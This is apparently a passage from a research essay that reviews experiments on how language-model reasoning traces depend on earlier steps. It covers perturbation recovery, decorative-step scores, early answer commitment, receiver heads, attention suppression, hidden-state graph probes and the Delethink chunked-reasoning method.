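|---|---|---|
| Another model's step | Adds one correct step | +6% |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the whole trace so far | −37% |
| Random characters | Scrambles the latest step | +18% |
| Encyclopedia text | Replaces the latest step with an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph | +158% |
| Wrong continuation | Adds a plausible but faulty step | +16% |
| Invented fact | Adds a false mathematical statement | +20% |
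| Unrelated reasoning | Replaces the latest step with the start of a trace on another topic | +35% |

Most models recover from nearly every change, meaning that at least five of the eight continuations are correct. Early changes do more harm than late ones, and small models recover less well than large ones. After a wrong continuation 30% of the way through a logic trace, eight of the nine models still answer correctly 94.2% to 99.8% of the time, compared with 63.4% for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. After five wrong continuations, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between each, the eight models answer correctly 84.9% to 99.1% of the time and the smallest 45.6%.

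The average lengths that von Recum and colleagues report are higher than these medians. A correct step from another model, for instance, lengthens traces by about 50% on average. Nearly all of that increase comes from Phi-4-reasoning-plus, whose traces become five times as long. Without it, the average increase is 6%. A correct step leaves nothing to repair, so the extra length in that model's traces probably doesn't come from recovery. Unrelated text, however, lengthens every model's traces by at least 53%.

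Recovery often starts with an expression of doubt. In unaltered traces, about 15% of sentences suggest that something earlier was wrong or irrelevant. This share rises sharply after a disruptive change and returns to normal within about five sentences. After an inserted Wikipedia paragraph about slavery, for example, one model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and returned to it. Adding "Wait" after unrelated reasoning inserted 10% of the way through the trace raises the recovery rate on the logic problems by 20.5 percentage points, but adding it after a wrong continuation raises the rate by less than one point. Much of the failure to recover from off-topic text therefore seems to come from not detecting it.

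Paraphrasing causes the most consistent loss of accuracy, although it is meant to keep all the content. The reworded text contains fewer doubts (about 7% of sentences), and the model continues in the same confident style. This matters for the modular picture because a note could carry every result forward and still change how carefully the model works. But a judge model found that 7% of the paraphrased mathematics traces were not equivalent to the originals, so lost content may explain some of the drop in accuracy.

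### Does recovery mean that the step wasn't needed?

These experiments leave most of the useful text in place. Except in paraphrasing, only the latest step changes, and the wrong continuations and invented facts are added without removing anything. A model can therefore recover by ignoring the damage, finding the same result elsewhere, deriving it again from earlier steps, or starting over from the problem, which it has already shown it can solve. The burst of doubt suggests that models usually detect the damage, so ignoring it can't be the whole explanation.

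Late changes may do less harm because a model has often stated its answer several times by 90% of the way through, which leaves more correct copies available. Accuracy fell much further when Liao and colleagues altered every remaining mention of the answer in a planted solution. That experiment used different problems and models, but a wrong number plausibly does more damage when no correct copy remains.

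Von Recum and colleagues also gave the damaged trace to a different model. QwQ-32B recovers in 97.1% to 99.3% of cases, whichever of three models wrote the beginning. The smallest model recovers in only 65.3% to 67.5%, even when QwQ-32B wrote the beginning. So recovery depends far more on the ability of the model that continues the trace than on which model started it. A different model can clearly take over, but we can't tell how much it relies on the existing trace, since it could also solve the problem from scratch.

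Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, try to separate repeated steps from unused ones by also damaging the surrounding text. They make small random changes to the numbers in a step, in all the steps before it, or in both. Each time they force an answer immediately after the step and record the probability of the answer that the full trace leads to. This gives two quantities:

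- necessity = (probability with the step intact) − (probability with it altered), while the earlier steps stay intact;
- sufficiency = the same difference, while the earlier steps are altered.

The step's True-Thinking Score is the average of the two, ignoring their signs. Some invented figures show how it works.

| Step | Earlier steps intact: step intact / altered | Earlier steps altered: step intact / altered | Necessity | Sufficiency | Score |
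|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A result that also appears elsewhere | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.60 / 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| A result that needs other steps to be useful | 0.95 / 0.35 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 |
| A remark with no effect | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary deletion test can't distinguish the first row from the third. The sufficiency test can, because it removes the intact copies.

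Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On the MATH problems, nearly 60% of steps are decorative for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. In the competition traces of a 7-billion-parameter distilled model, only 6.4% of steps score above 0.3. Decorative steps are mixed in with influential ones and are mostly intermediate calculations, though some are self-checks. In some examples, the earlier numbers are wrong and the self-check is right, but the model still gives the wrong answer.

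These shares are probably too high. The score relies on forced answers, so it misses steps that become useful only later. Sentence 22 of the bits trace would score close to zero for this reason, even though a later step uses its number. This would also explain why calculations make up so many of the decorative steps and why later steps score higher on average. Changing numbers is also a poor way to alter a plan, since a plan may contain hardly any.

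A pruning test makes the result somewhat more convincing. When Zhao and colleagues remove the lowest-scoring half of a trace's steps at once, Nemotron3-Super-120B's accuracy on MATH stays almost the same. Removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowers it. But a step that states the answer should have high sufficiency and so survive the pruning, in which case the model may only need to read the answer from that step. The test doesn't show that the model could have found the answer without the missing steps.

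Training a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on pruned traces is a better test of that, because the trained model has to solve new problems itself. Its accuracy on MATH stays at 88%, while its average trace shrinks from 732 tokens to 488. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but the new length is 66% of the original, a reduction of one third.) So at least some of the text was not needed to find the answer.

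Whether the model uses a step can also change while the words stay the same, and a reader's graph of the steps would not show the change. Zhao and colleagues make a steering vector from the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring steps and add it to a chosen step. When a model had disregarded its own correct self-check, adding the vector led it to the right answer up to 51% of the time.

### When the answer is settled early

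Steps can also lack influence because they come too late to change the answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) force an answer after every sentence and find the last point at which the answer changes. They report that Qwen3-4B's answer changes at all in only 32% of cases, averaged over four kinds of task.

That average combines very different results across tasks. With brief flips smoothed out, the model's answer is set before the first sentence of reasoning and stays the same in 98.8% of cases when the model is choosing a software tool, 67.0% for multiple-choice questions and 63.0% for search queries. On mathematics problems with numerical answers, the figure is only 23.5%, so the reasoning usually changes the answer.

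Even there, about half of the text (52%) comes after the answer last changes. On three much harder benchmarks, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science, the answer changes more often, but 32% to 67% of the tokens still come after the last change. The last change can be identified only in hindsight, because the answer might change again later in the trace. Even so, a probe can stop Qwen3-4B about 500 tokens early while lowering accuracy by less than 2%. On numerical problems, stopping 1,000 tokens early lowers accuracy by about 4%.

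In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compare such signals with what the text reveals. They train probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations, and ask another language model whether the text so far has indicated an answer. On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly recall questions, the probe does well from the start, while the model reading the text reaches similar accuracy only later. On a history question about the term "New World Order", the probe is over 90% confident in option B before DeepSeek-R1 writes anything, yet DeepSeek-R1 goes through all four options three times.

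The two signals move together more closely on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions. Boppana and colleagues measure the difference between the rates at which the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rise over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference falls from 0.417 on MMLU-Redux to 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-oss-120B, it falls only from 0.435 to 0.227. Difficulty also depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, the probe can predict the final answer early in the trace for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, but for a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version it starts near chance and improves sharply only in the second half.

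Backtracking and similar steps are less common when the answer is settled. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, they make up 2.0% of steps when the probe's confidence stays at or above 90%, and 4.5% otherwise. Boppana and colleagues take this as a sign that these steps reflect real uncertainty. The timing of the steps gives less support for that interpretation. For DeepSeek-R1, they are about twice as common just after a jump in the probe's confidence on MMLU, but not on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-oss, they tend to come before the jumps.

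The trace for an easy question can therefore look more modular than the reasoning for a hard one would be. Once the answer is settled, everything before that point could be replaced by a note giving only the answer, with little risk to accuracy, even if a reader sees many links between the earlier and later steps. A fairer test must cut the trace while the answer is still changing.

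## How far back does the model look as it writes?

Changing a trace and observing what follows shows which parts of it the model doesn't need, but not where the model normally gets its information. Attention weights are more direct evidence of that because they come from an unaltered trace. But they don't establish causation, so researchers also block attention to chosen sentences and measure what changes.

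### From tokens to sentences

There are too many raw weights to read. A trace of 4,200 tokens, about the average in the main data of Bogdan and colleagues, contains nearly nine million pairs of tokens, and each of the model's 1,920 heads has a weight for every pair. Bogdan and colleagues average each head's weights over all the pairs of tokens from two sentences. Suppose a later sentence has two tokens and an earlier one has three. The first later token gives the three earlier ones weights of 0.10, 0.02 and 0, and the second gives them 0.06, 0 and 0. The six weights add up to 0.18, so the head's average for this pair of sentences is 0.03.

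This produces one matrix per head, with a row for each later sentence and a column for each earlier one. The average of a column measures how much attention that sentence receives from later sentences. Bogdan and colleagues count only pairs at least four sentences apart, so the score reflects attention from a distance. Some heads' scores are nearly flat along the trace, while others have a few tall spikes.

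Kurtosis measures how spiky the scores are. For scores x with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

kurtosis = average of ((x − μ) / σ)⁴.

The fourth power lets a few extreme scores dominate the result. Suppose a head gives the same high score to some of 100 sentences and zero to the rest. The kurtosis is 1 if 50 sentences get the high score, 3.25 if 20 do, and 48 if only two do. Bogdan and colleagues average each head's kurtosis over the traces and call the heads with the highest averages "receiver heads". They have no fixed cut-off, and use the top 16 heads in most of their analyses and the top 32 for the bits trace.

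Kurtosis doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, so a head could spend 99% of its attention on the last few sentences and still count as a receiver head if the other 1% goes to two distant sentences. Receiver heads therefore show that some long-distance attention is very selective, but not how much attention goes that far back.

### What receiver heads attend to

The heads behave fairly consistently. When Bogdan and colleagues calculated each head's kurtosis separately for two halves of the problems, the two sets of values correlated at 0.67. The top 16 heads also tend to pick the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between the scores of any two. Randomly chosen heads already average 0.45, so much of the agreement isn't specific to receiver heads.

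These heads attend most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks, and very little to calculations. The smaller distilled Llama model shows the same ranking, though less clearly. Sentences with high scores also tend to have larger effects on distant later sentences under resampling, but the correlation is only 0.22.

If later text attends mainly to a few earlier sentences, that fits the modular picture, in which only a few items cross each boundary, but those sentences may not contain the results that are carried across. The score averages over all later text, so a number used only once, thirty sentences later, barely raises it. A plan that many sentences attend to slightly can score much higher. Receiver heads are therefore better at finding hubs than results that are used only once later.

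A sentence's position also affects its score, in two opposing ways. Late sentences score lower because each token's weights add up to one, so the same attention is divided among more sentences as the trace grows. Bogdan and colleagues give the example of two prominent sentences that each get half of a head's attention at sentence 20, whereas by sentence 100 there may be ten that get a tenth each. But a late sentence is also close to all the text that follows it, which raises its score. In a trace of 120 sentences, sentence 100 is never more than about twenty sentences away from the text that attends to it, while sentence 20 can be nearly a hundred away. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign in exploratory checks that position invalidates their findings, but they didn't correct for it beyond leaving out the nearest sentences. Since self-checks come mostly late and problem statements early, position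 could explain some of the differences between sentence types.

### Do these heads matter for reasoning?

Bogdan and colleagues also gave the reasoning traces to the base model, which had no reasoning training. The most-attended sentences get 1.8 times as much attention from the reasoning model's top 16 heads as from the base model's. Reasoning training may therefore teach the model to focus on a few earlier sentences, but Bogdan and colleagues call this conclusion tenuous, and the same comparison with the Llama model found no difference.

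They then switched heads off and had the model solve 32 mathematics problems sixteen times each. With all heads on, it answered 64.1% correctly. Switching off 128 heads made no significant difference, whether they were receiver heads or others from the same layers. With 256 heads off, accuracy was 48.8% when they were receiver heads and 52.7% when they were others. A clear gap appeared only with 512 heads off, more than a quarter of the total, when accuracy was 27.7% without the receiver heads and 37.3% without the others.

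This is modest evidence that receiver heads matter more than others. The 512 heads are also far more than the 16 that define the phenomenon in the other analyses. Switching off a head removes everything it does, including its attention to the sentence just before, so the drop in accuracy can't be attributed to the loss of distant text.

### Blocking attention to a sentence

Attention suppression tests individual links. The procedure keeps the finished trace fixed and goes through it twice for each sentence.

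1. The model reads the whole trace, and the experimenter records its probabilities for the next token at every position.
2. The model reads the same text again, but no later token can attend to the chosen sentence, in any layer or head.
3. For each later token, the experimenter computes the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities.
4. The score for a later sentence is the average of the logarithms of these divergences over its tokens.

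Repeating this for every sentence fills in a matrix of links.

Bogdan and colleagues compared the matrix with the one from resampling. The two correlate positively in 19 of the 20 traces, with an average rank correlation of 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The researchers consider this substantial because resampling is noisy and measures total effects, but a correlation of 0.20 is weak support for any particular link. If both kinds of score tend to fall with distance, the matrices would correlate somewhat even if the methods disagreed about which sentences at a given distance matter. The correlation is also higher for nearby sentences, so it gives less support to the long links, which matter most for the question of modules.

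### The long links in the bits trace

In the bits trace, Bogdan and colleagues pick out five links whose scores are local peaks in the matrix, higher than the scores around them.

| Link | Distance | Earlier sentence | Later sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 → 43 | 31 | Proposes checking the 20 bits, perhaps for a leading zero | States that the new method gives 19 bits |
| 43 → 65 | 22 | States that the new method gives 19 bits | Asks why the answers differ |
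| 12 → 66 | 54 | Proposes checking the 20 bits, perhaps for a leading zero | Explains that leading zeros don't count |
| 32 → 46 | 14 | Completes the decimal value | Decides to check the calculations |
| 32 → 59 | 27 | Completes the decimal value | Accepts the recalculated value |

The first three links belong to a correction in which the model doubts an answer, finds a conflicting one and explains the conflict. The other two connect a calculation to its recheck.

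Earlier, we listed what the model would need if we cut the trace after sentence 33. Four of these five links cross that cut, but they start from only two sentences, 12 and 32. The decimal value from sentence 32 was already on the list. We were unsure whether to include the leading zero suggested in sentence 12, because the model might have generated it again. The link from 12 to 66 is a reason to include it, since it suggests that the model drew on sentence 12 when it wrote the explanation in sentence 66. The link doesn't show that the model needed the suggestion to explain the conflict. Testing that would require removing the suggestion and resampling.

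The links from sentence 32 are harder to interpret because blocking that sentence doesn't hide the decimal value from sentence 59. Sentence 33 repeats the value, and sentence 58 has just recalculated it in the same form as sentence 32 ("419,424+6=419,430"). Perhaps the network uses the match between sentences 32 and 58 as a sign that the recheck succeeded, but we can't tell from the score.

The five links are also a small selection from the 2,701 pairs in the matrix. It is encouraging that they make sense to a reader, but to judge how strong this evidence is, we would need to know how many other pairs have similarly high peaks and make no sense.

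Attention also suggests where the parts of this trace begin and end. Using the sentences that receiver heads attend to most, Bogdan and colleagues divide it into setting up the conversion (13–19), computing the decimal value (20–33), finding the number of bits (34–41), noticing the conflict (42–45) and two rounds of checking (46–58 and 59–62). These parts look like good candidates for modules, but they are based partly on the researchers' own reading of the trace, and nobody has tested whether fewer links cross these boundaries than cross other points in the trace.

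### How quickly dependence fades

A few long links don't show what distance is typical. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) applies attention suppression to a simpler task, adding two numbers of four or six digits. It compares the finished Olmo-3-7B-Instruct with two publicly available versions from earlier in its training. The first was trained to imitate examples (SFT), and the second was trained further on preferences between answers (DPO). The finished model also had reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

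The data consist of 202 traces from 101 problems, with 5,598 units in all. A unit is a heading, a bullet point or a sentence. The effect of blocking unit i on a later unit j is

D(i → j) = (1 / |Tⱼ|) · Σ KL( p_clean,t ‖ p_suppressed,t ),

where Tⱼ is the set of token positions in unit j and the sum runs over the positions t in that set. The result is in nats, the unit of a KL divergence calculated with natural logarithms.

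| Version | Average effect on the next unit | Average effect 11 or more units later | Share of these distant pairs with an effect of at least 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.751 | 0.011 | 17.3% |
| DPO | 1.315 | 0.019 | 24.7% |
| Finished model | 1.424 | 0.022 | 26.1% |

In all three versions, the average distant effect is about 1.5% of the effect on the next unit. The finished model depends more than the SFT version on both distant and nearby text, by nearly the same factor. Later training therefore seems to have made the model more sensitive to what it has written without shifting that sensitivity further back.

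The final answer follows the same pattern. When Dalton groups the blocked units by position, the average effect on the finished model's answer tokens is at most 0.107 nats in the first four fifths of the trace and 0.489 in the last fifth. Early units probably influence the answer mainly through the units that follow them. Blocking the late units did not, on average, make the answer in the trace less likely, so even a fairly large KL divergence does not necessarily mean the model would have answered differently.

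Addition is a favourable case for locality. In column addition, each column needs two digits and a carry from the column before. The digits stay visible in the prompt, so only the carry has to come from the trace, and it comes from nearby. Dalton chose addition partly because its intermediate results are local and always known. The traces are also short, with about 28 units each. They come from the instruct version because the version meant for long reasoning produced unmanageably long outputs. A distance of eleven units is more than a third of a 28-unit trace but only a small part of a competition trace with 456 steps. These figures therefore show that a model can work locally when the task allows it, but they are much weaker evidence about long traces on harder problems.

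Locality also differs from modularity. If dependence fades with distance, the matrix will have a band of large values along its diagonal, as in Dalton's maps. Simon's rooms would appear as square blocks, with strong links inside each block and weak ones between neighbouring blocks. A trace built like Simon's polymer, with every step using only the one before it, would show a perfect band and no blocks. In traces of addition problems, the columns might well form blocks. Testing this would require comparing links between neighbouring units in the same column with links between neighbouring units on either side of a column boundary. Averages by distance can't show the difference because they mix the two.

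### How an average can hide a decisive link

The average effect of 0.022 nats between units at least eleven apart could come from weak effects spread evenly over all the pairs, or mostly from a few strong links. A trace of 28 units has 153 such pairs, so their effects add up to about 3.4 nats. Two links of about 1.5 nats each, slightly stronger than the average link between neighbours, would account for most of that total, with the small remainder spread over the other pairs. This is possible even though about a quarter of the pairs have an effect of at least 0.01 nats, because forty pairs at that level add only 0.4 nats.

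If all the distant text disappeared, a later unit might lose very little in the first case but could lose the one number it needs in the second. The mean can't distinguish the two cases, but the largest distant effect on each unit could. Dalton does use a maximum elsewhere in the study, to score a unit's importance by its largest average effect on any later unit or on the answer.

The number of distant units matters too. The last unit of an addition trace has only 17 units at least eleven units before it, while the last step of a 456-step trace has 445. If each of those 445 had an average effect of 0.022 nats, their effects would add up to nearly 10 nats, several times the effect of the nearest step. Each effect would probably be weaker in such a long text, and effects measured separately don't simply add up when all the units are removed together. Still, distant text could be important as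 a whole even though the average effect of a unit falls steeply with distance.

Averaging over a sentence's tokens can also hide a link. Suppose blocking a distant sentence changes one token of a ten-token calculation, a digit taken from that sentence, by 5 nats and the other nine by 0.001. The ordinary average, which Dalton uses, is about 0.5 nats. Bogdan and colleagues average logarithms, which corresponds to an effect of about 0.002 nats. A sentence whose tokens all change by 0.01 would score higher, even though none of them changes much. Averaging logarithms keeps a few extreme tokens from dominating the matrix, but in arithmetic a link may depend on a single token.

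Information that appears twice causes a different problem. Dalton had the models continue addition traces while unable to attend to the unit that uses a carry. This disrupted the answer little more than blocking a random unit did, apparently because the models could still get the carry from an earlier unit, such as "write down 2, carry 1". Blocking both units reduced the share of correct answers much more.

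| Version | Nothing blocked | Two random units blocked | Both carry units blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 92.9% | 89.3% | 57.1% |
| DPO | 78.6% | 71.4% | 60.7% |
| Finished model | 92.9% | 78.6% | 53.6% |

The sample is small, probably 28 of the 51 problems in the analysis set, because all nine percentages in the table are multiples of 1/28. Blocking the carry units also changed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing properly, so the missing carry may not be the only cause. It still seems true that a matrix made by blocking one sentence at a time can show weak links to a carried result simply because the trace contains the result twice, as the bits trace does in sentences 32 and 33.

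### A situation the model never meets

Suppression hides a sentence from the model but leaves the later text in place, which never happens in ordinary use. In the bits trace, with sentence 12 blocked, the model would still see "that approach to cross-verify" proposed in sentence 14, but not the doubt that prompted the check. Bogdan and colleagues list as a limitation that their method assumes the model can cope with such gaps. They compared the method with resampling to test this assumption, but a correlation of 0.20 leaves much of it unconfirmed.

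Blocking a sentence could distort the apparent range of dependence. Attention weights normally still have to add up to one, so the blocked sentence's share goes to other tokens. If nearby sentences usually receive more attention, blocking them disrupts the computation more, whatever they contain. Some of the sharp fall in measured dependence with distance would then come from the method. The form of the text may also contribute, because each line of a list depends on the previous one for its layout and phrasing. More than 91% of neighbouring pairs in Dalton's study exceed the 0.01 threshold, and it would be surprising if nearly every unit supplied a premise that the next one needed.

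The random pairs in the table roughly indicate the general damage from hiding any two units, which lowers accuracy by 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the version. Some of this drop may come from losing useful content in those units. In the SFT and finished versions, hiding the carry units lowers accuracy by a further 25 to 32 points, which general damage can hardly explain. In the DPO version, the further drop is only about 11 points.

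Such controls would also improve the evidence for long links. One could block an irrelevant sentence of similar length at the same distance and keep only the links whose effect is clearly larger. Cache eviction, which permanently drops stored information about earlier tokens to save memory, leaves gaps too, so a model's ability to cope with them also matters in practice.

### Do the blocked links match the textual ones?

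Lee and colleagues found that suppression scores did not match their textual graphs significantly better than a simple rule that links each step to the K steps just before it, for K = 1, 2, 3 and so on. They compared the two methods on precision (the share of proposed links that are in the graph) and recall (the share of the graph's links that are proposed). They concluded that the scores match the graph mainly because of the distance between steps.

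The success of the simple rule is some evidence of locality, because the rule could hardly do as well as the scores if textual links came equally often from all parts of the trace. But the model that annotated the graphs was instructed to expect nearby sources, so the graphs may exaggerate the locality.

The result is less informative about distant links. Suppose a graph has 100 links, of which 90 span one to three steps and 10 span more than fifty. A method that found all ten long links but missed ten short ones would have the same recall as the simple rule with K = 3, which finds all the short links and none of the long ones. The two methods would still give very different results when used to cut a trace. A better test would compare only pairs at the same distance. If, among pairs fifty steps apart, linked pairs had higher suppression scores than unlinked ones, the scores would contain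 information that the simple rule lacks.

Two features of the comparison could also produce a mismatch even if both methods worked well. First, the scores average logarithms, which can nearly erase a link that affects only one number. Second, the graph links each use of a result to its first appearance, but the network can read the result from a later restatement. If a trace states a value at step 40 and repeats it at step 198, a calculation at step 200 has a textual link to step 40, but blocking step 40 may change almost nothing. Here the network's dependence is shorter than the graph suggests, which supports the modular picture. Someone cutting the trace at step 100 would still have to carry the value forward, or the restatement at step 198 might never appear.

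### Graph structure in the hidden states

The network might also represent how steps fit together without any single attention link showing it. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026) looks for this structure in the hidden states, the internal activations at each layer. A DAG (directed acyclic graph) is a graph with one-way links and no path that returns to its start. The main tests use ProofWriter, a collection of short logic problems with known proofs. Each premise and conclusion is a node of the graph.

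Simple linear probes test whether three properties can be recovered from the hidden states: adjacency, distance and depth. In the bits trace, the model calculates 16⁴ in sentence 22, multiplies it by 6 in sentence 23, and adds the products one at a time in sentences 29 to 32. Adjacency is whether a link connects two nodes directly, as it does for 22 and 23. Distance is the number of links on the longest path between two nodes, which is five from 22 to 32. Depth is a node's place in the order from the first premises to the final answer.

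For Qwen3-14B, the probes recover all three properties best in the middle layers, peaking around layer 25. They do much worse if they see only the statement without the problem, or only word counts, and nearly fail if the labels are shuffled. Links that span several levels of the proof become readable in deeper layers than links between nodes at similar depths, so the network seems to need more processing to represent long logical connections.

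These spans are levels in a proof, though, not distances in a trace. In the main tests, the model reads only the problem and one statement. The probes therefore show that the model can work out from the problem where a statement belongs in the proof. They don't show that a late sentence draws on a particular early one, or that the same structure persists across thousands of tokens of natural reasoning.

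Zhong and colleagues come closer to answering that question by also reading the hidden states while the model writes, at places where its own text mentions a node. As the text grows, the recovered graph becomes more accurate in attempts that end in a right answer, but its accuracy stays roughly level in those that end in a wrong one. They then adjust Qwen3-4B's hidden states to bring the probes' output closer to the correct graph. On 121 examples that the model had originally got wrong, with three new continuations each, the number of correct continuations rises from 47 to 73 out of 363. On another 121 examples that it had originally got right, the number barely changes (332 to 334).

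This suggests that the represented structure can affect the answer. But the adjustment is calculated from the correct proof graph, so it may also give the model information it lacked about the solution. An adjustment of the same size toward a wrong graph would be a useful comparison.

Dalton's own probes are a reason for caution about this kind of evidence. At the end of the prompt, a probe predicts the carry into a column with 71% to 74% accuracy, against 57% for always giving the more common value. Two thirds of the way through the reasoning, its accuracy falls to between 57% and 61%, barely above the baseline. Pushing the hidden states along the probe's direction did not change the answer the way a different carry would. In another test on 64 pairs of problems, swapping a learned part of the hidden states produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for the SFT version and 12.5% for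 the finished model. These attempts may have targeted the wrong layers or tokens. But hiding the two written statements about a carry disrupted the models, so those statements have a clearer effect on the answer than anything the probes found inside the network.

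## Can a model keep reasoning after most of its trace has been deleted?

Delethink, a method that Aghajohari and colleagues published in October 2025, comes close to testing what a model would do if nearly all of its earlier text disappeared at once, which hiding one sentence at a time can't show. It deletes most of the trace at regular intervals and has the model continue from what remains.

Delethink was originally meant to save computation. In an ordinary trace, every new token attends to all the earlier ones, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the computation needed for attention. If the visible text never exceeds a fixed length, doubling the trace only doubles that computation. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training a small model to think for about 94,000 tokens on average would take 27 months on one H100 chip with the usual method and 7 months with Delethink.

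### Reasoning in chunks

The procedure has four steps.

1. The model reads the problem and reasons for up to C tokens. This is the first chunk.
2. If it hasn't finished, the procedure deletes everything except the problem, the first hundred tokens of the trace (which may contain a plan) and the last m tokens. Those last m tokens are the carryover.
3. The model reads what is left and adds up to C − m new tokens.
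4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model finishes or has used its maximum number of chunks, I.

The longest possible trace is therefore

C + (I − 1) × (C − m).

In the main experiments, C is 8K tokens (8,192), m is 4K and I is 5. The first chunk provides 8K tokens and each of the other four adds 4K, for a total of 24K. When the fifth chunk begins, the model has generated 20K tokens, but only the first hundred and the last 4K of them remain in its context, so nearly four fifths of the trace so far has been deleted.

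The visible text grows from the last 4K tokens at the start of a chunk to the last 8K at the end. A step can therefore always draw on an earlier step less than 4K tokens back. It can't draw on one more than 8K tokens back unless that step is in the first hundred tokens of the trace or the model has since repeated its content.

A 4K-token carryover holds about 140 sentences, roughly one whole trace in the main data of Bogdan and colleagues, where sentences average about 29 tokens. The longest of the links they pick out in the bits trace spans 54 sentences, so deletion would never separate its two ends. A model could succeed under Delethink even if every step drew on all of the previous hundred sentences. Success shows that a bounded state of a few thousand tokens can be enough, but it doesn't show that steps need little context.

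### Models that never trained with deletions

Aghajohari and colleagues first applied Delethink to finished models without further training. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Model | Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Ordinary | 29.3 | 23.6 | 33.9 | 19.2 |
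| 1.5B | Delethink | 37.2 | 29.5 | 34.6 | 19.9 |
| 7B | Ordinary | 54.4 | 40.5 | 50.7 | 37.9 |
| 7B | Delethink | 64.1 | 47.1 | 50.2 | 39.7 |
| 14B | Ordinary | 68.9 | 52.8 | 55.6 | 51.5 |
| 14B | Delethink | 71.8 | 52.5 | 57.5 | 52.2 |

The deletions barely hurt these models' accuracy, and the two smaller models did much better on the AIME problems. But the two methods probably didn't produce traces of equal length. Ordinary traces were limited to 32K tokens, which is about where these models stop improving with ordinary reasoning anyway, while Delethink's accuracy on AIME kept rising with limits of up to 128K. Aghajohari and colleagues suspect that a model under Delethink stops later because its context doesn't show how much it has already written.

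Extra length alone doesn't explain the gain. In another test, they let the 1.5B model keep its full trace, cut the text wherever it tried to finish, and added "Wait". Its average trace on AIME 2024 grew from about 17K to 25K tokens, and its accuracy fell to 24.6%. In one geometry problem, the model found the right answer (113) and repeated it through the first forced continuations, then reconsidered questions it had settled and ended with 15. Old text may therefore do a small model some harm, though adding "Wait" also encourages doubt, unlike silently deleting text.

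Larger models needed larger chunks. With 16K chunks, Qwen3-30B-A3B (30 billion parameters) matched or exceeded its ordinary accuracy, and GPT-oss-120B came close. With 8K chunks, both fell below their ordinary accuracy and gained less from longer thinking. By majority vote, GPT-oss solved 161 GPQA problems with Delethink and 159 without it, and Qwen3 solved 138 either way.

The two methods reached equal totals by solving somewhat different problems. In the conference version of the paper, Aghajohari and colleagues report that, of the GPQA problems Qwen3 solved by at least one method, 77% were solved by both and about 11% by each method alone. Two batches of ordinary traces would also differ on some problems, and without measuring how much, it is hard to tell whether the deletions caused the difference. The conference version also limits its main claim to models of up to 30 billion parameters.

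### How small can the carryover be?

Aghajohari and colleagues kept the chunks at 8K tokens, varied the carryover from 1K to 7K, and adjusted the number of chunks to keep the total at about 44K. The accuracy of the three distilled models hardly changed, but Qwen3-30B-A3B did better with larger carryovers on AIME and LiveCodeBench, where its traces are longest.

A 1K carryover is only about 35 sentences, so the result for the distilled models is better evidence for the modular picture than the main experiments. But the result is confounded, because a smaller carryover leaves more room for new text in each chunk, so the procedure deletes text less often. There are five resets in the whole budget at 1K and 36 at 7K. The benefit of having fewer resets could cancel out the harm from losing more text at each one.

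With chunks of 2K tokens (1K carried over), the distilled models almost never finished within their budget and wrote much longer traces than with larger chunks. Aghajohari and colleagues attribute this to how little text the models could see, which seems to bias them toward continuing rather than concluding. The models may also lose track of what they have already worked out.

### How many traces outgrow a chunk?

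Delethink deletes nothing from a trace that fits into the first chunk, so equal accuracy would mean very little if most traces were that short. Aghajohari and colleagues don't report how many traces exceeded 8K tokens, but we can calculate a minimum from their averages. On AIME 2024, the 1.5B model's ordinary traces average about 17K tokens with a limit of 32K. Even if every trace over 8K ran to the limit and every other trace stopped at exactly 8K, more than a third would have to exceed 8K to produce that average. The real share is probably much higher.

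Benchmarks with shorter traces test the deletions less. *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model's traces averaged 15.5K tokens on AIME 2025, 10.5K on GPQA-Diamond and 5.3K on MATH-500. Assuming the same limit, the same calculation guarantees only that at least about a tenth of the GPQA traces are longer than a chunk. MATH-500 traces are so short on average that the benchmark would hardly test the deletions.

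A long trace is evidence for Delethink only if it also reaches a correct answer. The best evidence from untrained models is a plot of the 30 AIME 2025 problems. It shows that the 1.5B model reliably solves several problems in very long traces that it rarely solves in short ones. A trace of 100K tokens goes through 23 resets.

There is no such check for the larger models. A 16K chunk deletes nothing from a 15K trace, so some of the near-perfect match could come from traces that fit in one chunk. *Reasoning Cache* (2026), for example, left 16K chunks out of its tests of Delethink on Qwen3-4B-Instruct because the model nearly always finished within one.

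A model might also recover from a reset by starting over. The problem always stays in context, so a model that has lost its place can solve it from the beginning if one attempt fits in a chunk. A run that kept only the problem would show how much restarting contributes, but the smallest carryover in the comparison was 1K.

### Training with the deletions in place

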